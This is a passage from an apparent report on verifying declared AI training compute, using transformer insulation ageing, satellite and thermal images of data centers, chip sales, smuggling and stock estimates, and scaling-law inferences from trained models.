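Transformers could provide a physical check on a load record. They reduce the grid's high voltage to a level that the site can use. In the large oil-filled type, paper insulates the copper windings, and oil carries away their heat. The more current flows, the hotter the windings become and the faster the paper breaks down. Electrical engineers estimate the speed from the temperature of the hottest part of the winding, called the hot spot:

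F = exp(15000/383 − 15000/(θ + 273))

F is the speed of ageing relative to the speed at 110 °C, and θ is the temperature of the hot spot in degrees Celsius. Adding 273 converts θ to kelvin, so 383 is 110 °C in kelvin. At 100 °C, F = exp(39.16 − 40.21) = exp(−1.05) = 0.35. Cooling the hot spot from 110 °C to 100 °C therefore cuts the speed of ageing to about a third.

Paper consists of cellulose, whose long chain molecules break one link at a time. The average number of units in each chain, called the degree of polymerisation (DP), is about 1,000 in new insulation. By about 200 the paper has become brittle enough for engineers to consider it worn out. The IEEE, the engineering society whose guide contains the formula, puts the time to reach 200 at 150,000 hours, or 17 years, at a constant 110 °C. If links break at a steady rate, then after t hours

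1/DP = 1/1000 + 0.004 × F × t / 150,000

where 0.004 is the difference between 1/200 and 1/1000. The table applies this to a new transformer.

| Hot spot | Speed of ageing (F) | DP after 90 days | DP after 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 °C | 1.00 | 946 | 461 |
| 100 °C | 0.35 | 980 | 710 |
| 90 °C | 0.12 | 993 | 881 |
| 80 °C | 0.036 | 998 | 960 |
| 65 °C | 0.005 | 1,000 | 994 |

A single 90-day training run is practically undetectable from the wear of a transformer's insulating paper. Even with a hot spot of 110 °C, the run lowers the paper's degree of polymerization (DP) by only about 5 per cent, and the DP of new paper can vary by more than that. Data centers also tend to install spare transformers and share the load between them. A transformer at half its rated load might have a hot spot of only 65 °C, at which the paper hardly ages.

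Several years of heavy use are easier to recognise. Suppose an operator claims that a site stood nearly idle for five years, with the hot spot at 65 °C, but it actually ran hard at 100 °C. The paper's DP should then be about 710, not the value of about 994 expected if the claim were true.

The steep formula has one advantage over the formula for chip wear. If the length of service is known, a large error in the measured ageing produces only a small error in the estimated temperature. At around 100 °C, overestimating the ageing by a factor of two raises the estimated hot spot by about 6 degrees. With air at 30 °C, that corresponds to overestimating the load by roughly 6 per cent. The advantage disappears if the load is known and the running time has to be estimated, because doubling the measured ageing then doubles the estimated time.

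### Peaks, weather and water

The temperature that an inspector calculates from worn paper is weighted towards the hottest hours, which cause almost all of the damage. A transformer that spends half its time at 80 °C and half at 120 °C has an average hot-spot temperature of 100 °C, but its average speed of ageing is (0.036 + 2.71) / 2 = 1.37, nearly four times the speed at a steady 100 °C. Two sites that used the same total energy can therefore have paper worn to very different degrees.

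If the air is 10 degrees warmer, the hot spot is also about 10 degrees warmer, and the paper ages almost three times as fast under the same load. Moisture and oxygen also speed up the damage, but the standard formula assumes dry, well-sealed insulation.

An inspector can deal with some of this by using the declared hourly load and local weather records to calculate the transformer's hot-spot temperature and how much its paper insulation should have aged. Other countries can check the weather records against their own archives. A large disagreement between the calculated ageing and the paper's measured condition would cast doubt on the load record. Moisture, blocked cooling or use at a previous site could also explain it, so the inspector would need to examine the transformer's maintenance history before drawing a conclusion.

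### Testing the paper and the oil

In the direct test, a laboratory dissolves a piece of the paper and measures how thick the solution is, since longer chains make a thicker solution. To get the sample, workers have to switch off the transformer and open its tank. The hottest paper is usually deep inside a winding, where they can't reach it without damage, so they may have to take paper from a cooler part. Transformers awaiting repair or scrapping would be the best candidates.

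Testing the oil is much easier, because workers can draw a sample through a valve. Broken cellulose releases chemicals such as furfural into the oil. One widely used relation for ordinary insulating paper is

log₁₀(furfural in milligrams per litre) = 1.51 − 0.0035 × DP

With this relation, a twofold error in the furfural concentration changes the estimated DP by 86. An inspector could still distinguish a DP of 994 from 710, but could not detect a 90-day run. Many modern transformers contain paper chemically treated to withstand heat better, which releases much less furfural. The 110 °C formula applies to this treated paper. An inspector would need a separate calibration for each type of paper.

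Replacing or cleaning the oil removes most of the furfural. Some moves back out of the paper over the following months, but the reading remains too low. Owners have good reasons to treat old oil, so fresh oil is weak evidence of deception. Many owners send samples every year or so to outside laboratories, whose old reports could show how quickly the paper was ageing before the oil was changed.

### Generators and batteries

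Generators have counters that record their running hours. A backup generator may run for only tens of hours a year, mostly in tests, while 90 days of continuous use adds 2,160 hours. An owner can replace a counter, but inspectors can check its reading against engine wear and records of oil changes and spare parts, which should match. Manufacturers often monitor large gas turbines remotely under service contracts, so a foreign manufacturer may hold a detailed operating record that the inspected state cannot alter. Inspectors also need a record of output to work out how much electricity a turbine generated, since it may have run at half power.

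Batteries lose capacity as they charge and discharge, and many contain electronics that count the cycles. A battery that smooths a training load would go through one shallow cycle per step, or about 7.8 million in 90 days at one step a second. Unusual wear of this kind might show that a site had smoothed its load. But batteries also lose capacity through age and heat, and a site that sells balancing services to the grid would also cycle its batteries often.

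### Power evidence and the five conditions

Electricity meters provide a known starting point because every billing period begins with a recorded reading, and the running total never falls. The record lasts only as long as someone keeps it, and the only thing that holds it in place is that several organisations may have matching copies. It also doesn't show what the electricity was used for, since cooling, inference and dummy calculations all draw power. The greatest weakness is in converting energy to compute, because energy use gives only an upper limit, which can leave room for as much hidden work as declared work.

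Wear in a transformer's paper insulation is harder to forge. Broken cellulose chains do not rejoin, unlike BTI damage in a chip, which partly heals, and a large transformer can weigh more than 100 tonnes and take years to replace. The paper's starting condition is known only approximately unless the manufacturer kept a sample. Load, weather and moisture all age the paper, and the standard formula calculates damage from temperature, which does not show what the electricity was used for.

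At the example site, the transformer's insulating paper would add little evidence about a single run. Suppose that 40 per cent utilisation heats the transformer's hot spot to 100 °C in 30 °C air, and that 20 per cent utilisation reduces the load by a fifth. At the lower utilisation, the hot spot would fall to about 79 °C and the paper would age only a tenth as fast. But after 90 days the DP would be 980 at 40 per cent utilisation and 998 at 20 per cent, too small a difference to expose a hidden run of 9 × 10^25 FLOP.

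## Satellite and thermal images of data centers

Most of a data center's power records belong to its owner or to companies that answer to the owner's government, but satellite images of the site are usually in foreign archives. A third party took, dated and stored them at the time, so the inspected state cannot alter them later. An inspector can also buy an image taken three years ago, before anyone suspected that the building would matter.

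A foreign archive of satellite images protects against forgery by the inspected state, but an accusing government could still doctor images from its own spy satellites to incriminate a rival. Public programmes such as the American Landsat and the European Sentinel satellites are safer sources because many users around the world hold copies of the same files. Inspectors can also compare images from competing companies.

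### The dates of Yongbyon's operation

Nuclear analysts have long used images in this way. After North Korea expelled the IAEA's inspectors in 2009, satellite images became the main public evidence of when the Yongbyon reactor ran. The plume from the reactor's cooling tower had been the easiest sign to see, but North Korea demolished the tower in June 2008. When the reactor restarted in 2013, analysts had to look for steam from other buildings and warm water entering the river.

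De Troullioud de Lanversin and Kütt took the reactor's operating periods from public histories of this kind and calculated that it made 12.1 ± 2.0 kilograms of plutonium between August 2013 and October 2015. An error of one month in those dates would change the total by only about 4 per cent. The stated uncertainty of 17 per cent comes from not knowing how hard the reactor ran. Their lower figure assumes 20 megawatts of heat for 70 per cent of the time, an average of 14 megawatts, and their upper figure assumes 25 megawatts for 80 per cent of the time, an average of 20. Steam shows that a reactor is hot but gives little idea of its power. A picture of a cold reactor also can't show whether workers are changing the fuel, which is why North Korea's shutdown of 70 to 100 days in 1989 is still a puzzle.

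### What visible images show

Ordinary satellite cameras record reflected sunlight. When each pixel covers 50 centimetres or less, an analyst can recognise the power and cooling equipment at a large data center, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. Substations look like grey concrete lots full of thin metal frames, although in hot countries they are often indoors. Backup generators look like plain rectangular boxes in rows. Cooling towers have a few large fans on top, while air-cooled chillers have many small ones. A warehouse can be as big, but it has trucks and loading bays around its edges instead of this equipment.

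Images are especially good for dating construction. The report gives the example of a 100-megawatt data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. Its builder, Khazna, announced on 15 October 2024 that work had begun, and an image from the day before shows disturbed ground. On 21 April 2025, Khazna said that the steel structures were complete. However, an image from 3 April shows unfinished foundations, and the visible steelwork was only nearing completion in late August. The report acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". An inspector could use the same method to check a state's claim that a building was still empty when a hidden run took place.

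The floor of a data hall is visible for only a few weeks before the roof goes on, and it may show how many rows of equipment the hall will hold. Once the building is finished, ordinary images show little change from month to month, and the Federation of American Scientists considers them poorly suited to tracking a site's operation.

### From cooling fans to chips

Epoch AI uses cooling equipment to estimate how much computing equipment a site can support. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a model fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. It predicts the capacity of each unit from its type, its size, and the number and diameter of its fans. The next step is

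IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

IT power is the power available to the computing equipment. The overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting, which the coolers must also remove. At a Google building in Omaha, analysts counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and the model gave a total cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit for the site lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute, which is equivalent to about 212 megawatts under the industry's standard conversion.

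Most estimates are less accurate. Where Epoch AI had another figure for comparison, the model's predictions were between 77 and 118 per cent of that figure. Epoch AI had adjusted the model using those same comparisons, so its errors could be larger at new sites. The group expects 80 per cent of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, and product specifications allow for errors of up to a factor of two.

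The analyst must also identify the equipment correctly. Epoch AI once mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which is impossible for a building of that size. The standard Amazon design has no obvious fans outside, so the model doesn't work on it, even though such a building can hold tens of thousands of chips.

Independent evidence helps to catch these mistakes. Epoch AI had six estimates of the power of each building at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, ranging from 139 to 190 megawatts. Some came from company reports and permits, which a hostile state would not publish.

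The number of chips depends on their model, which can't be seen from above. Epoch AI usually infers the model from what the owner was buying about three months before the building opened. For the 100-megawatt example site, with 83.3 megawatts for computing, an uncertainty of a factor of 1.4 either way gives a range of 42,500 to 83,300 accelerators, if the inspector knows the chip model. At 40 per cent utilisation for 90 days, they would perform between 1.3 × 10^26 and 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP.

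These estimates cover only sites that analysts already know about. As of 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 per cent range of 30 to 79 per cent. It finds most sites through announcements, news reports and earlier research. Epoch AI argues in *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* that large sites are hard to hide because their chillers are so big. That is probably true of a new gigawatt campus, but a state could divide the same chips among existing industrial buildings. The Federation of American Scientists doubts that analysts could reliably find even large data centers without a lead on their location.

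### Signs that a site is running

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* dates the growth of a Chinese data center in Inner Mongolia from seven high-resolution images. Analysts judged that a building was in use partly because its fans had coloured fringes around them. Satellites typically record different colours a fraction of a second apart, so a turning blade appears in a slightly different place in each colour.

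| Date | What analysts saw | Estimated IT power |
|---|---|---|
| 8 October 2023 | Land clearing | None |
| 11 June 2025 | Building 1 complete, some fans turning | 42 MW |
| 5 March 2026 | Water vapour over Building 1; a crane still over Building 4 | 42 MW |
| 12 May 2026 | Fans turning at Building 4, cars parked outside | 87 MW |
| 18 August 2026 | Fans turning at Building 5 | 170 MW |

The timeline has no observations between 11 June 2025 and 5 March 2026. Building 1 was probably in use throughout that period, but its owner could have switched it off for months or run it at full power without affecting the estimate.

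Spinning fans are also weak evidence of computing, because an owner can run them while the chips are idle. A plume of water vapour over a cooling tower requires some heat, but plumes form more readily in cold, damp air, so the absence of one in summer doesn't mean the tower is off. The megawatt figures describe each building's capacity. To estimate how many chips were there, Epoch AI used a report that about 76 per cent of the area's racks were occupied, a figure that satellites can't check.

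### What an infrared sensor measures

Heat is a more direct sign of compute use. A data center does almost no mechanical work, so nearly all the electricity it uses becomes heat. A site that draws 100 megawatts must release about 100 megawatts of heat to the air or water.

Every surface gives off infrared radiation, and the amount rises steeply with temperature. A thermal camera measures this radiation and calculates the temperature from it, using an assumed emissivity, which is how well the surface radiates compared with a perfect emitter. At ordinary outdoor temperatures, a 5 per cent error in emissivity causes an error of almost 4 degrees. The camera also measures only surfaces. Warm air rising from a chiller is nearly transparent to it, so it mostly detects radiation from the metal beneath the air. *Satellite-derived Land Surface Temperatures Strongly Mischaracterise Urban Heat Hazard*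 (2025) makes a similar point about studies of hot cities, where surface temperature can be a poor guide to the conditions people experience.

An analyst can estimate how much heat a warm surface is losing from

P = A × [εσ(T⁴ − T₀⁴) + h(T − T₀)]

P is the heat lost in watts and A the area of the surface in square metres. T is the temperature of the surface and T₀ that of its surroundings, both in kelvin. The first term is radiation, where ε is the emissivity and σ is a physical constant, 5.67 × 10^-8. The second term is heat carried away by the air, where h rises with wind speed, from about 10 in a light breeze to about 30 in a wind of 6 or 7 metres per second.

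Suppose a surface with an emissivity of 0.95 is at 310 kelvin (37 °C), 10 degrees warmer than its surroundings. It loses about 61 watts per square metre by radiation. The air removes another 100 in the light breeze or 300 in the stronger wind, for a total of 161 or 361. Heat loss at the same surface temperature can therefore vary by a factor of more than two. Sunlight adds further error because it can deliver up to 1,000 watts per square metre of roof, which is what Khazna's announced 100 megawatts would average over the announced footprint of 100,000 square metres. Night images avoid this problem once the building has lost the day's heat.

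### Where the heat goes

Little of a data center's heat leaves through the roof because the cooling system carries it elsewhere. The link between temperature and power therefore depends on the type of cooling.

Air-cooled equipment uses fans to blow heat away. Removing 100 megawatts with air that warms by 10 degrees takes about 10 tonnes of air a second. If the fans move twice as much air, it warms by only 5 degrees and the equipment looks cooler in a thermal image, even though the site uses the same amount of power. An analyst can count the fans in an image but cannot measure their speed.

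Cooling towers get rid of most of their heat by evaporating water, so the air coming out may be hardly warmer than the air going in. A 100-megawatt site that relied on evaporation alone would use about 3,500 tonnes of water a day, so its water bills might be a better guide to its power use than its temperature.

A site that discharges its heat into a river is easier to measure. A discharge of 100 megawatts would warm a river flowing at 10 cubic metres a second by 2.4°C once the water had mixed. An analyst who knew the flow could calculate the heat output from the temperature difference between upstream and downstream.

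For the other designs, the best approach would be to calibrate the images against meter readings from the same site. If an inspector had reliable readings for a few of the dates, the images from those dates would show how hot the equipment looked at a known load in known weather. Comparing images of the same equipment would also cancel most of the error in emissivity. No such comparison seems to have been published yet for any data center, and the Federation of American Scientists lists thermal imaging of working sites as a subject for future research.

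### Resolution

Landsat has recorded surface temperatures for decades, but each pixel covers a large area. *HeatMat* (2026), which compares a simulation of a Detroit district with a Landsat image, gives a thermal resolution of 100 metres and one image every 16 days. At that resolution, a 1,000-square-metre bank of coolers that is 20 degrees warmer than the ground around it would fill a tenth of one pixel and raise the pixel's average by only 2 degrees. The Detroit simulation reproduced the pattern of warm and cool areas well, but its absolute temperatures differed from Landsat's. *HeatMat* attributes this to the lack of atmospheric and emissivity corrections in the Landsat image.

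Commercial satellites can now capture much more detail. SatVu's HotSat-2, launched on 30 March 2026, has a thermal resolution of up to 3.5 metres. At that resolution, the same coolers would fill about 80 pixels. SatVu's first satellite failed in late 2023 after about six months, so the company's archive is of little use for inspecting activity in 2024 or 2025.

Better resolution would not be enough to determine utilisation. If the example site ran at 20 per cent utilisation instead of 40, its power would fall by about a fifth, and equipment that had been 10 degrees warmer than the air would be only about 8 degrees above it. A change in the wind can easily cause the same 2-degree difference.

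### The gas turbines near Memphis

The best-known thermal images of an AI site show its power supply. xAI's Colossus data center in Memphis, Tennessee, opened in 2024 and used gas turbines to generate some of its electricity on site. In April 2025, after a flight on 31 March, the Southern Environmental Law Center, a legal advocacy group, reported 35 turbines there. Mayor Paul Young replied that only 15 were on and that the company was storing the others at the site.

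The group then had a photographer fly over with a handheld thermal camera. *Elon Musk's xAI accused of pollution over Memphis supercomputer* (The Guardian, 2025) reports that the new images showed 33 turbines giving off significant heat, so all of them were probably running. xAI did not respond to the newspaper. In June, after the group gave notice of a lawsuit, the company said that the turbines were "operating in compliance with all applicable laws" (Sainz, 2025, *Elon Musk is spending billions on an enormous supercomputer facility in Memphis*). This statement addressed the complaint that the turbines lacked permits, but did not say how many were running.

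These images could show which turbines were running because turbine exhaust is hundreds of degrees hotter than the air. An analyst can tell a running turbine from a cold one without knowing the wind or the exact emissivity. The images didn't measure power directly, because a turbine may run at part load and stays warm for a while after it stops. But if all the turbines were alike and equally loaded, 33 of them would generate 2.2 times as much power as 15. The local utility's meters would not have recorded any of this electricity.

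A satellite picture from 1 July 2025 showed at least 24 turbines, according to the Southern Environmental Law Center's *Memphis health leaders grant air permit for xAI data center* (2025). Because it was a visible-light image, it could not show which ones were running.

Reporters repeated the exercise with a drone in late January 2026, at a power plant in Southaven, Mississippi, that supplies xAI's second Memphis data center. Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'* found 15 turbines running. Public records showed that xAI had used at least 18 of the 27 since November, so the images were accurate for that moment but missed at least three turbines that had run at other times. xAI did not answer Floodlight's questions either.

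### How many images are enough

An archive of images is a sample of a site's history. If a site runs for a fraction p of the time, and an inspector has n clear images from independent, random moments, the share of images that show it running has a standard error of

√(p × (1 − p) / n)

If a site runs 80 per cent of the time, an estimate of that share from ten images has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 10) = 0.126, or about 13 percentage points. There is also an 11 per cent chance that all ten images will show the site running, which would suggest that it never stopped.

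| Clear, independent images | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 3 | 23 |
| 10 | 13 |
| 40 | 6 |
| 160 | 3 |

Landsat's 16-day cycle gives five or six chances during a 90-day training run. If cloud covers half of them, about three images remain.

A data center tends to run or stand idle for weeks at a time, so ten images from the same fortnight may provide little more information than one. Images also overrepresent seasons with clear weather and the times of day when many satellites pass over. These satellites' orbits are public, so an operator could save the unfinished model and pause the run during a pass. Stopping for three hours every 16 days would reduce running time by less than 1 per cent. Commercial satellites that customers can direct to a site at short notice are harder to avoid, especially several together.

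Images are more useful for checking a claim that a site stood idle, because one clear picture of hot equipment would contradict it. If a secret run lasted 90 days and an inspector had ten images from random dates in that year, the chance that at least one fell within the run would be 94 per cent. The images would still need to show reliably whether the site was working or idle.

A data center's heat disperses within hours, so a thermal image that isn't taken at the time can't be obtained later. Graphite at the Trawsfynydd nuclear station, by contrast, still held a record of past operation when a team sampled it in 2022, about three decades after the station shut down. Governments that expect to negotiate limits on AI could order regular thermal images of the largest known data centers now, even if they have no immediate use for them.

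### Images and the five conditions

Image archives do well on two of the five conditions for a good trace. They provide an excellent starting state, since an old picture can show bare ground where the data center now stands. They also stay in place, because the inspected country cannot remove them. A country can still hide evidence from satellites by putting a roof over a site's coolers or sending its heat into a river. It can also claim a false purpose for a visible building, as South Africa did at Vastrap.

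Stored images do not fade, but new ones can be taken only when a satellite passes overhead and the sky is clear. The images completely fail the condition that a trace have only one possible cause, because an accelerator turns the same electricity into the same heat whether it is training a model, answering users' questions or doing dummy calculations, and the coolers look identical in all three cases.

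Images can only partly establish how much computation a site performed. Analysts can estimate the site's capacity from its cooling equipment, to within a factor of about 1.4 in most cases, and use a series of images to find the dates between which it could have been operating. Calculating FLOP also requires the chip type and utilisation, which are not visible from outside. At the example site, images might confirm that the building was finished and its coolers were warm throughout the 90 days, but they would look almost the same whether the owner had declared every operation or left out 9 × 10^25 of them.

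## Upper and lower limits from chip stocks and trained models

Satellite images can't show which accelerators a building holds, but inspectors may be able to trace them through the companies that made and sold them. A country cannot have done more computing than its accelerators could do in the time it had them, so an inspector who knows the stock can calculate an upper limit on compute without measuring wear or power. A finished model can provide an estimate of the lower limit, because training it must have taken a certain amount of arithmetic.

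### What a chip count can rule out

Setting utilisation to 100 per cent in the formula for compute gives the upper limit. An H100 can do at most about 10^15 16-bit operations a second, or 3.2 × 10^22 a year. A country with 1,000 H100s would need almost 16 years to match the 5 × 10^26 FLOP used to train Grok 4, or about eight years if it used only 8-bit operations. If the count of chips is right, that country has not trained such a model.

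Uranium feed limits an enrichment plant's output in a similar way. A tonne of natural uranium contains 7.1 kilograms of uranium-235, so it cannot yield more than about 7.6 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium. In South Africa, inspectors could go further by accounting for the uranium-235 left in the tails and other waste.

Uranium enrichment leaves depleted uranium, or tails, that inspectors can weigh, but idle chips leave no such material. If a country's accelerators could have done 10^27 operations and it declares 4 × 10^26, inspectors have no physical residue to account for the other 6 × 10^26, and chip wear is too imprecise a measure to do so. They can only check the count of the chips themselves. The number a country has made or imported should equal the number it still has, has scrapped and has sent abroad.

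### Sales, memory and packaging

Epoch AI's *AI chip sales* estimates how many accelerators the largest chip designers have delivered. For NVIDIA, Epoch AI takes the company's quarterly revenue from AI computing, splits it among chip models using the company's comments to investors, and divides by estimated prices. It converts the results to H100-equivalents by comparing each chip's peak rate of 8-bit arithmetic with an H100's. Most of its 90 per cent ranges run from about two-thirds of the central figure to about 1.5 times it.

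Data on the supply of parts can help check these figures. Epoch AI tracks three inputs: the silicon wafers that become processors, the packaging that joins processors to memory, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory chips that supply an accelerator with data. If the sales estimates implied more HBM than the world's factories produced, the estimates would be wrong.

Memory supply is especially useful for estimating the output of Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, because it limits how many accelerators the company can finish. Epoch AI estimated Huawei's 2026 output by adding up how many accelerators each source of memory could support.

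| Source of memory | Huawei accelerators in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Stockpiled Samsung HBM and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Other smuggled HBM | 80,000 |
| Total | 1.5 million |

The total is equivalent to 880,000 H100s. About a third of the accelerators depend on stockpiled or smuggled memory, so an inspector who looked only at China's own memory factories would miss them.

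A state can also stockpile processor parts in one year and assemble them in another, so factory output for a single year is weak evidence of how many accelerators it finished in that year. The Decoder reports an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Huawei had stockpiled more than 2.9 million processor dies (individual pieces of silicon) made by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. Huawei's 910C accelerator contains two dies, so the stockpile would have been enough for about 1.45 million accelerators. SemiAnalysis credits this stockpile with sustaining Huawei's production in 2024 and 2025.

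### Customs records and physical counts

Customs records show where finished chips went. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses these records to estimate that 72 per cent of the AI computing capacity sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including Chinese-made chips.

Two countries' records of the same trade should also agree. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Selling these chips is legal in China, so importers there had little reason to hide them from customs. A treaty that limited China's own computing would give them more reason to do so.

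Counting chips provides the best direct evidence that some are missing. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) cites press reports that Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 NVIDIA GPUs, while NVIDIA's inventory of Megaspeed's sites found equipment equivalent to about 86,000. The difference of 50,000 comes to roughly 111,000 H100-equivalents, nearly twice the capacity of the 100-megawatt example site. A count cannot show where the missing chips went, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none reached China.

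Cheating can also make a chip count wrong. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, describes a US indictment that charges three people linked to the server maker Supermicro with plotting to ship $2.5 billion of servers containing NVIDIA chips to China. According to a company blog by SoftwareSeni, the scheme involved using a hair dryer to help swap serial numbers and keeping dummy servers in warehouses. The blog is a weak source, but swapped labels and dummy servers could clearly mislead an inspector. To guard against this, the inspector would have to switch on a sample of the servers and identify the chips electronically.

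### How many chips smugglers have moved

Epoch AI estimated the number of chips smuggled into China in two ways. It first added up public allegations of diverted chips, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents, nine-tenths of them from the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases. It adjusted this total for false allegations and undetected smuggling, assuming that between 10 and 80 per cent of diversion is detected, and got a median of 530,000. It then multiplied the number of dealers in China by the likely sales per dealer and got 700,000.

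The table compares the combined result with two other estimates, in H100-equivalents and with 90 per cent ranges. CNAS (2025), another think tank, estimated that smugglers moved about 140,000 chips in 2024, which Epoch AI converts to 103,000 H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives an estimate for 2025 from its own simulation.

| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Both years |
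|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | – | – |
| ChinaTalk | 140,000, from CNAS | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

The three estimates agree within their ranges, but they are not independent. ChinaTalk reuses the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI based its dealer estimate partly on the CNAS method. The estimates are also sensitive to single cases. News of the Supermicro indictment raised ChinaTalk's median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000. The estimates depend largely on what share of smuggling is detected, which the evidence can't settle. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, searched six months of government records and concluded that its findings almost certainly understate the number of diverted chips.

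### China's total stock

ChinaTalk adds smuggled chips to three other sources to estimate how much computing capacity China can use.

| Source | H100-equivalents | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Chips in other countries, used remotely | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million |
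| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

ChinaTalk reports that a colleague, working separately, also arrived at about 2.8 million by estimating how much capacity China's AI companies would need to train and run their models. He called this method less precise than counting chips and said both figures could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out.

A reader's comment on the first article cites a Chinese government speech that is something like a declaration. The speech put the country's AI computing capacity at 1,590,000 petaflops (a petaflop here is 10^15 operations a second) at the end of 2025. That equals about 1.6 million H100s if the figure is for 16-bit operations, but only 0.8 million if it is for 8-bit operations. The 16-bit reading is close to the 1.8 million total of ChinaTalk's first three rows. An inspector would have to establish the number format before deciding whether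 anything was missing.

At 10^15 operations a second each, 2.8 million H100-equivalents could do at most 8.8 × 10^28 16-bit operations in a year. Large training runs typically reach 30 to 50 per cent utilisation, according to Epoch AI, and at that level the chips could still complete 50 to 90 runs the size of Grok 4. An upper limit based on chip stocks can therefore rule out a large training run in a country with 1,000 chips, but is of little use for detecting one extra run in China or the United States.

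### Scrapped, rented and foreign-hosted chips

Neither ChinaTalk nor Epoch AI subtracts failed chips. Including them makes the upper limit too high, which is a safer error than making it too low. An inspector who wants a tighter limit has to decide which claims of scrapping to believe, because a state could move working chips to a secret site and report them as scrapped.

False claims about old chips would matter little, because the A100s that China bought legally between 2020 and 2022 amount to about 62,000 H100-equivalents, or 2 per cent of the total. But if China falsely reported that a tenth of its 650,000 Huawei 910Cs had failed, it could hide about 50,000 H100-equivalents, nearly enough to fill the example site. Inspectors could ask owners to keep failed chips so that they can be counted. A similar precaution would have helped account for the plutonium in American waste.

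Dates also matter, because the stock grows so fast. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter doubles every nine months. If a country's stock grows at that rate, a three-month error in the date changes the estimate by about 25%.

Foreign-hosted chips are the largest item in ChinaTalk's table and have the widest range in absolute terms. ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud companies how much of their capacity served Chinese customers, and none would answer. Training needs fast connections between the chips in a cluster, but the cluster can be far from its user. The delay in sending data over long distances is therefore a weak reason to doubt, as ChinaTalk does, that Chinese developers could use overseas chips for large training runs. Fortune (2025) relays a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives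 full of data, intending to train models there and take them home.

A national limit therefore has to include rented computing, and the records of it belong to companies in other countries. Those companies may be more willing to help than the inspected state. But the same chip must not count in full towards two countries' limits, so inspectors would need to know who used it and for how many hours.

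*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed tracking every new data center accelerator from the factory so that an owner could not secretly buy more than it declared. Shavit acknowledged that companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of accelerators, some of which governments might never locate. His system could therefore miss training runs small enough to use only those unaccounted chips.

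### The arithmetic in a trained model

A finished model offers evidence of computing that actually took place. For a dense model, in which every parameter takes part in processing every piece of text, training compute is approximately

C ≈ 6ND

N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) processed in training, counting repeats. For each token, making a prediction takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Working out how to correct the error takes about four more operations, for a total of about six per parameter per token.

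For a dense model with 10^12 parameters and 2 × 10^13 training tokens,

C ≈ 6 × 10^12 × 2 × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^26 operations

The example site, at 40 per cent utilisation, would take about 58 days to do this.

An inspector who has the model file can count its parameters, N, exactly. An inspector who can only query the model may be able to estimate N from how many questions about obscure facts the model answers correctly. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites research suggesting that language models store about 2 to 4 bits of knowledge per parameter. At that rate, a model that stored 3 × 10^12 bits would have between 0.75 and 1.5 trillion parameters.

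The file does not record D, so the inspector has to infer it from how well the model performs. The classic way to relate the two is a scaling law, a formula for how a model's prediction error falls as it grows and trains on more text. DeepMind's Chinchilla study of 2022 fitted

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

where L is the average error on new text. The study also led to a rule of thumb of about 20 training tokens per parameter, which is the ratio in the example. Both are now history as descriptions of how developers train models, but the formula shows why recovering D is difficult.

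For the example, the formula gives an error of 1.801, of which only 0.077 depends on D. If the inspector measured L just 1 per cent too low, the estimate of D would rise from 2 × 10^13 to 5.1 × 10^13. A measurement 1 per cent too high would lower it to 0.95 × 10^13. The inspector would also need to test the model on text like its secret training data, or the constants would not apply.

### From test scores to compute

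Benchmark scores are easier to compare between developers. Epoch AI found that accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, rises by about 12 percentage points for every tenfold increase in training compute above 10^24 FLOP. If we use this relationship to estimate compute from a score, a 3-point error in the score changes the estimate by a factor of 1.8. The method stops working near the top of the scale, where extra compute barely raises the score.

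Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, avoided this problem by combining results from 38 benchmarks and 179 models into one scale of capability. On that scale, a model's score S rises with the logarithm of its training compute:

S = k ln C + b, and therefore C = exp((S − b) / k)

The quantity b represents the quality of the training methods and data. From three families of Meta's Llama models, the team estimated k at 0.168 on average. An error of 0.1 in S then changes the estimated compute by a factor of 1.8. The S values of the ten best models in the study were within about 0.2 of one another, equivalent to a factor of 3.3 in compute.

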